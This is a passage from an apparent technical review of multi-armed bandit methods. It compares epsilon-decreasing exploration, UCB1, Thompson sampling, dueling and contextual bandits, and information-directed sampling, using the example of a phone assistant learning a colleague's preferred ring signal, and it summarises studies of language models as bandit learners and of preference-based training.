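2. Pick the arm with the highest θₐ.
3. Observe the reaction and add one to that arm's s or f.

The agent therefore picks each arm with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. After the same three opening reactions, these probabilities are 73% for the soft ring and 13% each for vibrating and the full ring. After an unlucky first call, the agent is less likely to choose vibrating but may still try it.

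As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and bad arms rarely produce the highest draw. Suppose the assistant has tried each signal 100 times and seen approval rates of 70%, 50% and 40%. By a normal approximation, it would choose the soft ring on about one call in 600 and the full ring on about one in 200,000. Under the 375/t schedule, it would still be choosing all three signals with equal probability at this point.

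*Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that for yes-or-no rewards, regret grows at the Lai–Robbins rate, the lowest possible for a uniformly good learner. In the form given by *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), for any small positive number η,

R(T) ≤ (1 + η) · Σ Δₐ ln T / kl(μₐ, μ₁) + a term of order K/η².

Regret is also at most of order √(KT ln T), whatever the gaps are. No algorithm can guarantee a rate better than √(KT), so another algorithm could improve on this bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

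UCB1 and Thompson sampling both favour arms that might be the best. Information-directed sampling also accounts for how much the agent would learn from a trial, which matters when feedback from one arm gives information about others.

### How often each method tries a bad arm

Suppose the phone has a fourth signal, a siren that the colleague approves of 5% of the time. The table compares the expected number of trials of each inferior signal over 10,000 calls. The schedule uses c = 5 and d = 0.2 as before, so ε = min{1, 500/t} with four arms. The UCB1 figures come from a rough calculation that ignores chance and assumes the method keeps all four scores equal. The last column is (ln T)/kl, the rate that Thompson sampling approaches over long horizons.

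| Signal | Approval rate | Random trials, 500/t schedule | UCB1 | Lai–Robbins rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft ring | 50% | 500 | 309 | 106 |
| Full ring | 40% | 500 | 156 | 48 |
| Siren | 5% | 500 | 38 | 10 |

The schedule sounds the siren 500 times because the soft ring is hard to distinguish from vibrating. UCB1 sounds it about 38 times, and Thompson sampling perhaps ten. This difference may not matter much when an inferior arm is only slightly annoying, but a colleague would notice it when the arm is a siren.

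With the original three signals, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 3.9 ln T, as calculated earlier. The 1/t schedule randomly picks each inferior signal with probability 125/t. Over T rounds, this gives about 125 ln T trials of each, so the leading term of the schedule's exploration regret is (0.2 + 0.3) × 125 ln T = 62.5 ln T, about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure.

Both figures are asymptotic rates. Over a realistic number of calls, the ratio is smaller, about 7.5 at 10,000 calls and about 10 at a million.

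Most of the excess comes from the safety margin in c. Without it, the exploration term in this office could be as low as 5.7 ln T. The rest comes from trying the full ring as often as the soft ring. Other safe schedules can have exploration terms even larger than 62.5 ln T. The guarantee in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* requires an exploration rate of at least 1,200/t in this office, which gives an exploration term of at least 200 ln T.

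UCB1's proven bound of 66.7 ln T is slightly worse than the schedule's 62.5 ln T, but the comparison is misleading because the schedule really does make all those random choices, while UCB1 may lose far fewer approvals than its bound. At 10,000 calls, UCB1's bound is 616 lost approvals, but the rough calculation predicts about 109. Auer and colleagues also give a more complicated method, UCB2, which keeps to each chosen arm for a block of rounds. Its proven rate in the office can come arbitrarily close to 4.2 ln T, but getting closer increases a separate constant in the bound.

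### The case for epsilon-decreasing exploration

Epsilon-decreasing exploration is simple, and its choice probabilities are easy to calculate. The arm with the best average has probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other arm has probability ε/K. At call 750 under the 375/t schedule, the assistant uses the leading signal with probability 67% and each of the others with probability 17%. A designer can later use these probabilities to estimate how a different rule would have performed. UCB1 is deterministic apart from ties, so it gives one arm probability 1 and the rest 0. Thompson sampling's probabilities are harder to calculate and usually require numerical integration or repeated simulation.

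The method also works with any estimator, such as a neural network that predicts reactions, because the agent only has to identify which arm looks best. UCB1 needs a valid bound on each estimate's error, and Thompson sampling needs a distribution it can draw from. Both can be difficult to get for a complicated model.

Finally, random exploration tolerates delayed feedback. Suppose the colleague reports all of the day's reactions in the evening. UCB1's scores would hardly change during the day, so the assistant might use the same signal for every call unless the designer modified UCB1 to count trials still awaiting a reaction. Epsilon-decreasing exploration and Thompson sampling would both keep trying different signals because they draw at random, so this is an argument against UCB1 in particular.

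### Comparisons in practice

Random exploration remains popular largely because of the older experiments. In 2005, Vermorel and Mohri tested several methods on 1,000 arms over 10,000 rounds. The rewards were normally distributed, with means and standard deviations drawn at random between 0 and 1. They also used real data on how long web pages took to load. A well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule did very well on the artificial problems, but the best method on the real data was their own algorithm, POKER, which assigns a value to the information a trial would bring. They did not test UCB, and with only ten rounds per arm, a method that has to try every arm several times would have had few rounds left to use what it learned.

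*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) also tested UCB1 and a variant called UCB1-Tuned, which uses a smaller bonus for arms with less variable rewards. It compared the methods in 12 settings, combining 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms with reward standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Each experiment lasted 1,000 rounds, with results averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε and softmax, which picks arms with higher averages more often, beat the other methods on almost every task. Softmax had the lowest regret in nine settings, and UCB1-Tuned had the lowest in the other three, which had the noisiest rewards and at most ten arms.

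These results depend heavily on tuning. Kuleshov and Precup chose the best parameters separately for each setting, which a real agent cannot do. On the least noisy problem with ten arms, softmax had a regret of 4.2 with one parameter value and 54.1 with another. They also started every average at 1, the highest possible mean, which makes even a greedy rule try each arm. They did not include Thompson sampling in the comparison.

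Their other experiment simulated 360 patients in an opioid addiction trial, using results from a real trial in 2001–2002. Patients arrived over 30 weeks, and the algorithm received each outcome two weeks later. Among in-patients in the original trial, one treatment had succeeded 77% of the time and the other 22%. The average number of patients treated successfully was 240.7 for UCB1-Tuned, 239.2 for softmax, 235.6 for epsilon-greedy, 227.9 for UCB1 and 154.2 for randomization, so all four bandit methods coped with the delay. Their advantage over randomization may be smaller than it looks, because an even split at those success rates should give about 178 successes, not 154.

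Later comparisons usually include Thompson sampling. *Adaptively Optimize Content Recommendation Using Multi Armed Bandit Algorithms in E-commerce* (2021) found that Thompson sampling earned more than the other methods in the first half of a simulated test, but not throughout, and that it did better than UCB1 on the industrial datasets. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis, reports that Thompson sampling often performs better in practice, while UCB methods have slightly stronger guarantees. For an assistant that receives yes-or-no reactions and a few signals, Thompson sampling seems the better default because it needs no gap estimate and handles delayed feedback.

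### Language models as bandit learners

A designer could also skip the bandit rule, put the colleague's past reactions into a language model's prompt and ask the model to choose the next signal. Early results were discouraging. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies from 2024 and early 2025 in which most models chose greedily, although careful prompting improved the results of some, including GPT-4.

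Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found the same tendency in more recent tests, reported in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to choose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold, with 200 runs of 100 choices in each condition. At the least random setting, when both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models chose the same planet for at least 80 of the 100 choices in 90% to 97% of runs. With success rates of 75% and 25%, they picked the better planet 95% to 98% of the time, but this is less impressive because they nearly always tried planet X first and X was the better one. Making the output more random did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 picked the better planet only 65% of the time, and its average reward fell from 74 to 50. The models had to answer with a single letter,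 so they could not reason first.

When two options are close in quality, a learner that settles too early can get stuck with the worse one. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model on delegating arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, the models tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it, while UCB mostly chose the better helper.

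Choi and colleagues then tested larger groups of models that exchanged answers. In a question-answering task where ten models each held different documents, prompting them to balance exploration and exploitation led to higher regret than choosing partners at random. In another group, GPT-5 consulted the same weaker model in 294 of 297 interactions. An external rule based on LinUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to a linear prediction of each partner's usefulness, reduced regret in both groups. The benefit continued after they stopped updating the rule.

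The models' difficulty may lie in judging uncertainty rather than in intending to explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with rarer or more novel choices, and was only weakly associated with wider coverage of the options. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, rarity, novelty and coverage all increased with the stated intention.

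Training can help too, but the results depend on what it rewards. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB calculations, and others learned by reinforcement, with rewards based on the bandit's payoffs, on the true means of the chosen arms, or on agreement with UCB. The trained models matched UCB and Thompson sampling on average, even over horizons six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some of the models trained to imitate UCB achieved lower average regret than UCB by being greedier, but a lower average doesn't help a person whose preferred option the model stopped trying early on.

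Training on task success alone can reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment models discovered when they had no task to complete. Reinforcement learning on tasks cut the share that one model, Qwen3-4B, discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. Although this was not a bandit problem, the trained model had the same weakness of exploring too little.

The two-option tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may explore better. None of these experiments measured human preferences. For now, the evidence supports having the language model interpret the colleague's reactions and a bandit rule choose the signal.

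## Learning from ratings, sanctions, comparisons and paid questions

The methods in the last two sections all need a numerical reward after each choice. When that reward depends on someone else's preferences, the agent has to get the number from the person, who might rate a signal, complain about it, compare it with another or answer a question about it. Each kind of feedback leaves something about the person's preferences undetermined, however much the agent collects.

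### Ratings and sanctions as rewards

A rating is the simplest feedback to use. After each call, the colleague at the next desk scores the signal from 1 to 5, and the assistant updates that signal's average. If the assistant rescales the scores to a 0–1 range, it can use any of the earlier methods. With enough calls, the averages show which signal has the highest mean rating, but they don't show how much each step on the scale matters to the colleague.

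If the steps on a rating scale represent unequal differences in contentment, the wrong arm can have the highest mean rating. Suppose the soft ring always leaves the colleague at 50 on a hidden 100-point scale of contentment, and the colleague rates it 3. The full ring leaves the colleague at 0 half the time and at 90 the other half. The colleague rates the first outcome 2, being too polite to give a 1, and the second 5. The soft ring has the higher mean contentment, 50 against 45, but the full ring has the higher mean rating, 3.5 against 3. Combining several people's ratings requires a further assumption about how their scales compare. If one colleague uses only 4 and 5 while another uses the whole range, adding their scores gives the second colleague up to four times as much influence.

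Sanctions, such as thanks or complaints, arrive only when someone bothers to react. If the colleague complains about one in five of the signals they dislike, the complaint rates are 6% for vibrating, 10% for the soft ring and 12% for the full ring. The order is still correct, but the differences are much smaller. If the assistant counts each call without a complaint as a success, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 84 ln T soft rings, compared with 11.5 ln T when the colleague reacts to every call.

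The assistant also can't separate how often the colleague dislikes a signal from how readily they complain about it. Suppose the colleague dislikes 30% of vibrations and complains about half of those, but dislikes 50% of soft rings and complains about only a fifth of those. The complaint rates are then 15% for vibrations and 10% for soft rings, so the soft ring looks better even though the colleague dislikes it more often.

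### Simulated agents that respond to other people's reactions

Nirav Ajmeri and Munindar Singh worked on Elessar, Nest and Exanna, three frameworks for personal agents that take account of other people's reactions. All three were evaluated in simulated societies.

Agents in Elessar, the framework behind the location-sharing app described earlier, start with numerical utilities for each person's values, such as privacy and pleasure, and do not learn from reactions. These utilities can already reflect the sanctions an action would attract. An agent calculates each action's total weighted loss and its largest single loss, then picks an action that compromises between keeping the two low. In the Times Square example, posting publicly has a total loss of 4.5, of which 4 is Harold's loss of privacy. Sharing only with Frank's mother has a total loss of 5, but no single loss exceeds 2, so the app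 chooses it.

The largest loss here is the largest loss on any single value, not the largest total for any person. Frank loses 5 in total when the app shares only with his mother, which is more than the 4 Harold would lose from a public post. If the rule added up each person's losses before finding the largest, it would choose the public post.

Ajmeri and colleagues compared Elessar with following the primary user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive option and taking a majority vote. The worst-off person's average utility was −0.57 under Elessar, −1.15 under the majority vote and −1.55 under the most restrictive option. Elessar also had the highest average utility in the mixed society, but the majority vote did slightly better in a society where most people cared little about privacy. Elessar has no exploration rule because its agents already have people's preferences.

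Nest agents learn from other agents' reactions. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) tests them in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. At each step, an agent stays at home or visits a park, a café or a clinic that offers vaccination. Healthy agents can sanction a visibly ill agent by forcing it into quarantine. They can also tell it what punishment to expect, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly. The agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

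The agent's reward rises by 1 when it achieves a goal and falls by 1 when it is sanctioned. The agent treats explicit warnings and hints as possible sanctions, giving a warning 50% of a sanction's weight and a hint 30%. The table shows results after training, averaged over 20 runs.

| Society | Reactions that agents receive | Healthy | Deceased | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
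| Primitive | None | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 0.19 |
| Penalty | Sanctions | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Emote | Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Tell | Sanctions and explicit warnings | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Nest | Sanctions and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

The researchers kept the total frequency of reactions the same in the last four societies, so Nest's advantage does not come from more frequent feedback. But Nest agents also feel guilt or pleasure about their own behavior, and Tell agents do not, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of hints. Emote is a closer comparison because its agents have these feelings too.

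The results also depend on the reward values the researchers chose. Dying carries a penalty of 2, the same as two quarantines. An agent with mild symptoms faces a 50% chance of a sanction, so the expected penalty of 0.5 does not by itself outweigh a goal worth 1. An agent learns from the reactions how often others object, but the designer decides how much each objection counts. The researchers also assume that every reaction is honest and that agents understand it. Tzeng and colleagues report the learning rate and other settings but no exploration rule, which would determine how often infected agents went out to see what would happen.

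*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, which adds explanations. It simulates 200 agents deciding whether to wear masks, half of whom value only health and half only freedom. Each agent explains its choice to an observer, who accepts or rejects the explanation and responds with a sanction. The agent then learns from its own payoff plus that sanction. In one baseline, agents share all their information, and in the other they share the rule behind their decision. Exanna agents share that rule but leave out private details unrelated to either agent's values.

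Over ten runs of 30,000 steps, observers accepted 60% of Exanna's explanations, compared with 58% in both baselines. Exanna's average social payoff was 0.70, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 for the baselines. Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information, while the baseline agents withheld almost none. Some of the improvement came from freedom-loving agents, who received more negative sanctions at first and then learned to act against their own goals. Their preferences in the simulation did not change, so an agent that only watched their behavior would misjudge what they wanted.

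Exanna uses epsilon-greedy exploration, but the paper does not give the value of ε or a rule for reducing it. With two actions and a constant ε of 0.1, an agent would still choose the action it estimates to be worse 5% of the time at the end of the run. None of the three studies reports a schedule for decreasing ε.

### Comparing two options

People often find it easier to choose between two things than to score either one. In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two arms in each round and observes only which one the person prefers. The assistant might vibrate for one call, ring softly for the next, and then ask the colleague which was better. It counts the wins for each pair to estimate p(i, j), the probability that arm i beats arm j.

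The Bradley–Terry model reduces these probabilities to one score per arm. If arm i has score sᵢ, then

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Under this model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the colleague prefers vibrating to the soft ring 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3. If they prefer the soft ring to the full ring 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. The model therefore predicts odds of 7 to 2 that they prefer vibrating to the full ring, a probability of 78%, even if the assistant has never compared the two.

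Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can't reveal whether the colleague likes all three signals or hates them all. The model also infers strength of preference from consistency, so it can't distinguish a colleague who always prefers vibrating by a little from one who always prefers it by a lot. *Inversion*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, adds that the model assumes preferences do not depend on context. It therefore fits people poorly if their choices change when they are tired or overworked.

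The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles. Suppose three colleagues take turns answering. One ranks the signals vibrate, soft ring, full ring; another ranks them soft ring, full ring, vibrate; and the third ranks them full ring, vibrate, soft ring. Vibrate then beats soft ring, soft ring beats full ring, and full ring beats vibrate, each two times out of three. No signal is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. If the assistant compares each pair equally often, the model gives all three signals the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

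When a Condorcet winner c does exist, the usual dueling regret of comparing arms i and j is

(p(c, i) + p(c, j) − 1) / 2.

Comparing vibrating with the soft ring gives a regret of 0.1, and comparing the two rings gives about 0.24. The regret is zero only when the agent picks the winner for both places in the pair. Another version, weak regret, counts only the better arm of the pair. It suits a person who can read two answers and use the better one, but it is less suitable here because a colleague has to hear both signals.

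Relative upper confidence bound, or RUCB, applies the optimism of UCB1 to these comparisons. In its basic form, each round has four steps:

1. For every pair, calculate an optimistic estimate u(i, j) of the probability that i beats j. This is i's share of wins against j plus √(α ln t / n), where n is the number of comparisons between them and α is slightly above 0.5. Set u(i, j) to 1 for pairs the agent has never compared, and u(i, i) to 0.5.
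2. List the arms whose optimistic estimate is at least 0.5 against every other arm, and pick one of them at random. If the list is empty, pick any arm at random.
3. As its opponent, pick the arm with the highest optimistic chance of beating it.
4. Ask the person to compare the two, and update the counts.

Suppose that by round 60 vibrating has beaten the soft ring in 14 of 20 comparisons. With α = 0.51, the soft ring's optimistic chance against vibrating is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, so the assistant may still compare the two. If vibrating has won 140 of 200 comparisons by round 600, that chance is 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.43. Once every other signal's optimistic chance against vibrating is below 0.5, the assistant pairs vibrating with itself, so it simply vibrates. Regret then grows in proportion to log T. In the cycle above, the list in step 2 eventually empties, and the assistant goes back to picking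 at random.

### Training language models on comparisons

Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to train language models on human preferences. The prompt is the context, and the possible responses are the arms. The language model writes two responses to a prompt x, and an annotator marks one as better. A separate reward model r then learns to predict these choices by minimizing

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

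where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It replaces r(x, y) with β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the response, and β is a constant. In both methods, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect. The comparisons therefore don't show whether even the preferred response was acceptable.

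Training becomes a bandit problem when the developer collects new comparisons as the model changes, because someone has to choose which responses to compare. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews several ways to choose them. One method treats training as a contextual dueling bandit, tracks the reward model's uncertainty and uses Thompson sampling to choose the pairs. ActiveDPO estimates uncertainty from the gradients of the model in training, so the comparisons it chooses depend on what that model has yet to learn. Other methods favor responses unlike those the model has already tried, much as UCB1 favors rarely used arms.

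Chen and colleagues report that choosing comparisons by uncertainty has considerably reduced the human feedback needed without lowering the quality of the result. They also report that performance can be sensitive to how developers scale and regularize the reward. Exploration is also difficult because the model produces its own training data. Trying more varied responses covers more possibilities but can make training unstable.

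Some methods they review look for an equilibrium instead of a single best response. In the office cycle, an assistant that picked each signal a third of the time would be in equilibrium, since no other rule would beat it in more than half of their comparisons. This handles cycles, but each colleague would still hear their least favorite signal on a third of calls.

Choosing efficient comparisons can also leave some people out. *Inversion* argues that querying wherever the model is most uncertain may undersample minority groups, and recommends a minimum number of queries for each group. DPO also gives more weight to the preferences of the most active users if the starting model's training data came mostly from them.

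### Sharing evidence across people and situations

So far, the assistant has learned about each signal separately. Before each choice, a contextual bandit also receives information about the situation, such as who is in the room and whether a meeting is under way. It can then apply what it learns from one person or situation to others.

The linear version describes each available option by a list of features, x, and assumes that its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, x·θ. Linear UCB learns the unknown weights θ in these steps:

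1. Keep a matrix V, which starts as λ times the identity matrix, for a small positive λ, and a vector b, which starts at zero.
2. Estimate the weights as θ̂ = V⁻¹b.
3. Score each option as x·θ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where β sets the amount of optimism, and pick the highest.
4. Observe the reward r, then add xxᵀ to V and rx to b.

The bonus is large for options that differ from anything the agent has tried. Suppose the first feature is 1 whenever the phone rings aloud, and the second is 1 when it rings aloud during a meeting. After 99 rings outside meetings, with λ = 1, the bonus for another such ring is 0.1β. For a ring during a meeting, it is about 1.005β, because the agent has no evidence about the effect of meetings. The agent can apply everything it has learned to a new colleague who has the same features as an old one.

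Under standard assumptions, regret grows roughly like √T, slower than the T^(2/3) limit mentioned earlier for epsilon-greedy methods. But the rule can only learn differences that its features capture. If the new colleague wears a hearing aid and no feature records this, the assistant treats their unusual reactions as noise and keeps making the same mistake while its bonus shrinks.

### Learning morality scores with human-like representations

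Features also determine which actions an agent treats as similar, and so how much harm it does before it learns to avoid a whole class of actions. If a person scolds a robot for stealing candy, the robot should also become less likely to try other forms of theft. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether agents generalize in this way better when they judge similarity as people do.

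The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions and collected human scores from 0 to 100 for each. They also collected judgments of how similar the actions were from people, from embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers) and from several GPT models. Each agent used one model's similarities to predict the score of an action from the scores of related ones. It learned on 25 of the actions over 1,000 rounds. In each round, it used Thompson sampling on its predicted rewards to choose from ten of them. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested each agent on the other 25 actions.

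Agents earned higher average scores and chose fewer actions scoring below 50 when their similarity judgments agreed more closely with people's, both while learning and on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues found the same general pattern for ten human judgments, including honesty and fairness, except that closer agreement about an action's difficulty did not significantly help on new actions. They suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

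The researchers simulated more than 2,300 runs with artificial scores so that they could vary the agreement directly. For three learning methods, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.75 with average reward and −0.70 to −0.80 with the number of immoral actions. Below a certain level of agreement, the agents did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, which learns about each action separately and doesn't generalize between them.

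The feedback in the human-data experiment was much less noisy than an assistant could expect. Each reward was the action's average human score plus noise with a standard deviation of only 1 point on the 100-point scale. For the ten judgments, the scores were averages over 20 raters, so the agent learned a group's view rather than one person's. The researchers separately asked nine language models to choose actions after reading the earlier rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, so better representations could not help much. The correlation between agreement and average reward in that test was only 0.1.

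### Learning how a person weighs several objectives

A single overall rating does not show why someone liked an option. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, presented in 2026) studies users who rate several aspects of an option as well as the whole. A hotel guest, for example, might rate the price, the location and the stay overall. The overall rating is a weighted sum of the separate ratings, and the agent has to learn each user's weights.

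An agent that ignores these weights has linear regret for some users whenever the options involve a trade-off. One restaurant may have the best food and another the lowest prices. Any rule that treats all users alike will then keep sending either the users who care most about food or those who care most about price to the wrong one.

Learning the weights is difficult because they vary from one occasion to the next. If a guest cares slightly more about price today, the overall rating changes more when the price rating is high. Good options therefore give noisier evidence about the weights than bad ones. In a small example, Cao and colleagues gave two objectives true weights of 0.5 each and drew 80 ratings from a single option. The estimated weights were 0.44 and 0.57 when both objectives had average ratings of 0.2, but 0.23 and 0.77 when the averages were 0.8.

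Both pairs of estimates add up to about 1, so both would predict the overall rating of the option they came from quite well. But the second pair would predict the rating of a cheap restaurant with poor food badly. To separate the weights reliably, the agent needs options that do well on one objective and badly on another.

Their algorithm gives less influence to observations with high ratings when it estimates the user's weights. It then scores each option by its predicted overall rating plus two bonuses. The first is larger for options the agent has rarely tried, and the second is larger for options that would reveal more about the weights. The second bonus resembles the one in linear UCB, but it uses estimated ratings because the agent sees the actual ratings only after choosing.

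Regret grows roughly like √T when the weights stay hidden, and like log T when users reveal them after each choice. In simulations with five users, 25 options and eight objectives, the algorithm had much lower regret over 5,000 rounds than the existing methods, and the regret of those that ignored preferences grew linearly. The simulated users' weights did not depend on the option, as the model assumes. But real guests who enjoyed their stay may rate everything about it more generously, and the agent could then overestimate how much they care about location.

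### When asking has a cost

In all these methods, people provide feedback for free. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that has to pay for it. In each round of their bandit alignment problem, the agent either uses an arm or asks the person about one. Arm a produces outcome 1 with probability φₐ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person's preference θₐ, between 0 and 1, is the reward if the outcome is 1, and 1 − θₐ is the reward if it is 0. The mean reward of arm a is therefore

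φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ).

The agent sees the outcome but never the reward. It can ask about arm a, and the answer is yes with probability θₐ. Each question costs 1, which equals the range of possible rewards. With φ = 0.9, for example, the mean reward is 0.74 if θ is 0.8 but 0.26 if θ is 0.2, and the agent can distinguish these cases only by asking.

Several familiar methods have linear regret here. An agent that asks a question every 100 rounds loses at least T/100 over T rounds. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε also keeps paying for questions. An explore-first agent stops asking, but it may have settled on the wrong arm.

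An agent using Thompson sampling never asks a question, because it picks only actions that might be the best, and asking earns −1 while every arm earns at least 0. The agent starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely and never learns more about θ, so every arm keeps an expected reward of exactly one half. (The paper also states that the agent picks the arms uniformly at random forever. That holds at first, but as the agent learns about φ, arms with more predictable outcomes become more likely to be the best. The regret is linear either way.) UCB fails for the same reason.

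### How information-directed sampling decides when to ask

Information-directed sampling compares what an action costs with what the agent would learn from it. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimize

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gained in this round).

Information here means the expected reduction in uncertainty about all the φ and θ values. Jeon and Van Roy show that one more observation of a quantity provides between 1/(4n) and 1/(2n) units of information, where n is the number of earlier observations plus two for the prior. The best mixture never needs more than two actions.

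Suppose the assistant's leading signal has an expected regret of 0.1. With n around 500, using it again provides about 0.001 units of information. A question has an expected regret of 1.6, which is the 0.6 that the best signal would have earned plus the price of 1. With n around 10, it provides about 0.05 units. The ratio of squared regret to information is 10 if the assistant always uses the signal and 51 if it always asks. Asking with a probability of about 2.6% lowers the ratio to 8.5, so the assistant asks about once in 39 rounds.

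Now suppose n has reached 5,000 for the signal and 100 for the question, and the signal's expected regret has fallen to 0.02. Asking no longer lowers the ratio, so the assistant uses only the signal. But it learns less from each use than from the one before. If nothing else changed, asking would become worthwhile again once n for the signal reached about 16,000. The assistant asks less often over time but never stops for good, and its uncertainty determines when it asks.

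The rule is better at deciding when to ask than what to ask about. All questions cost the same, so the assistant picks the most informative one, which is roughly the one it has asked least. It may therefore ask about the full ring even when the colleague clearly dislikes it. The assistant would waste fewer questions if the rule measured information about which arm is best instead of about every φ and θ.

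For a problem with A possible actions, counting both arms and questions, Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret is at most √(33 ln(4T)) · A^(3/4) · T^(3/4). This grows more slowly than T, so the method is consistent, but the bound is loose. With 16 arms and 16 questions, it falls below the greatest possible regret of 2 per round only after about 1.1 billion rounds. The method did much better than the bound in their experiment, which averaged ten random problems of this size. Its regret grew roughly as √t, while the regret of two explore-first agents, which tried every action 100 or 500 times, grew linearly.

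The experiment did not include an epsilon-decreasing agent, and the proof that epsilon-greedy fails covers only a constant ε. Suppose the agent chooses at random among all the arms and questions with probability of order t^(−1/3), and otherwise uses the arm with the highest estimated reward. By the same calculation as for the earlier t^(−1/3) schedule, its regret is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. This guarantee is better than the T^(3/4) proved for information-directed sampling, but worse than the √t seen in the experiment. A decreasing schedule therefore avoids the failure of Thompson sampling without calculating information, but it asks questions at random, even when the answers are no longer useful.

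## Learning from the choices of people who are still learning

People also reveal their preferences through their choices, without being asked. An assistant that sees someone pick the same signal day after day can infer that they like it. Most methods for learning from choices assume that the person already knows what they want and only occasionally chooses wrongly. That assumption fails for anyone who is still trying things out. Someone in their first week at a new desk may pick the soft ring because it suits them, because they have never tried vibrating, or because they tried it once at a bad moment.

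### The inverse and assistive bandits

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, define two problems of this kind. In the inverse bandit, a person plays an ordinary bandit, and an observer who sees only which arms they pick has to work out the rewards. In the assistive bandit, the observer can also act. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, based on the arms used and the rewards received so far.
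2. The assistant sees the request and picks an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant picked and receives its reward. The assistant does not see the reward.

In the shared office, the colleague now asks for a signal before each call, and only the colleague knows whether it bothered them. The approval rates are still 70% for vibrating, 50% for the soft ring and 40% for the full ring, but the colleague doesn't know them at the start either.

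Helping is easy if the colleague does know what they want. Suppose they ask for vibrating 80% of the time and for each ring 10% of the time, by mistake. The assistant can simply use the signal they have requested most often. It goes wrong only when a ring is level with or ahead of vibrating in the count, and for each ring the probability of this after t requests is at most e^(−t(√0.8 − √0.1)²). These probabilities shrink so fast that they add up to a finite number. In general, if the person requests the best arm with probability f* and arm i with a smaller probability fᵢ, then

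expected regret ≤ Σ Δᵢ / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Here the bound is about 1.5 approvals in total, however long the assistant runs. An ordinary bandit learner's regret would keep growing at least like log T, but here somebody else has already done the learning.

Chan et al. consider a colleague who is still learning and is "noisily greedy", meaning that they ask most often for whichever arm has the highest average so far. Alone, such a person can get stuck just as a greedy algorithm can. The assistant can prevent this by reserving a sparse but endless set of rounds for each arm, much as Robbins's learner did, and using the most requested arm in all remaining rounds. The reserved rounds keep correcting the colleague's averages, so the colleague comes to ask for vibrating most often. The pair is therefore consistent, although the assistant never sees a reward.

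This result sets no limit on how long the process takes. Old requests stay in the count, so if the colleague mostly asks for the soft ring during the first 200 calls, they may have to ask for vibrating on most of the next 200 before the assistant switches.

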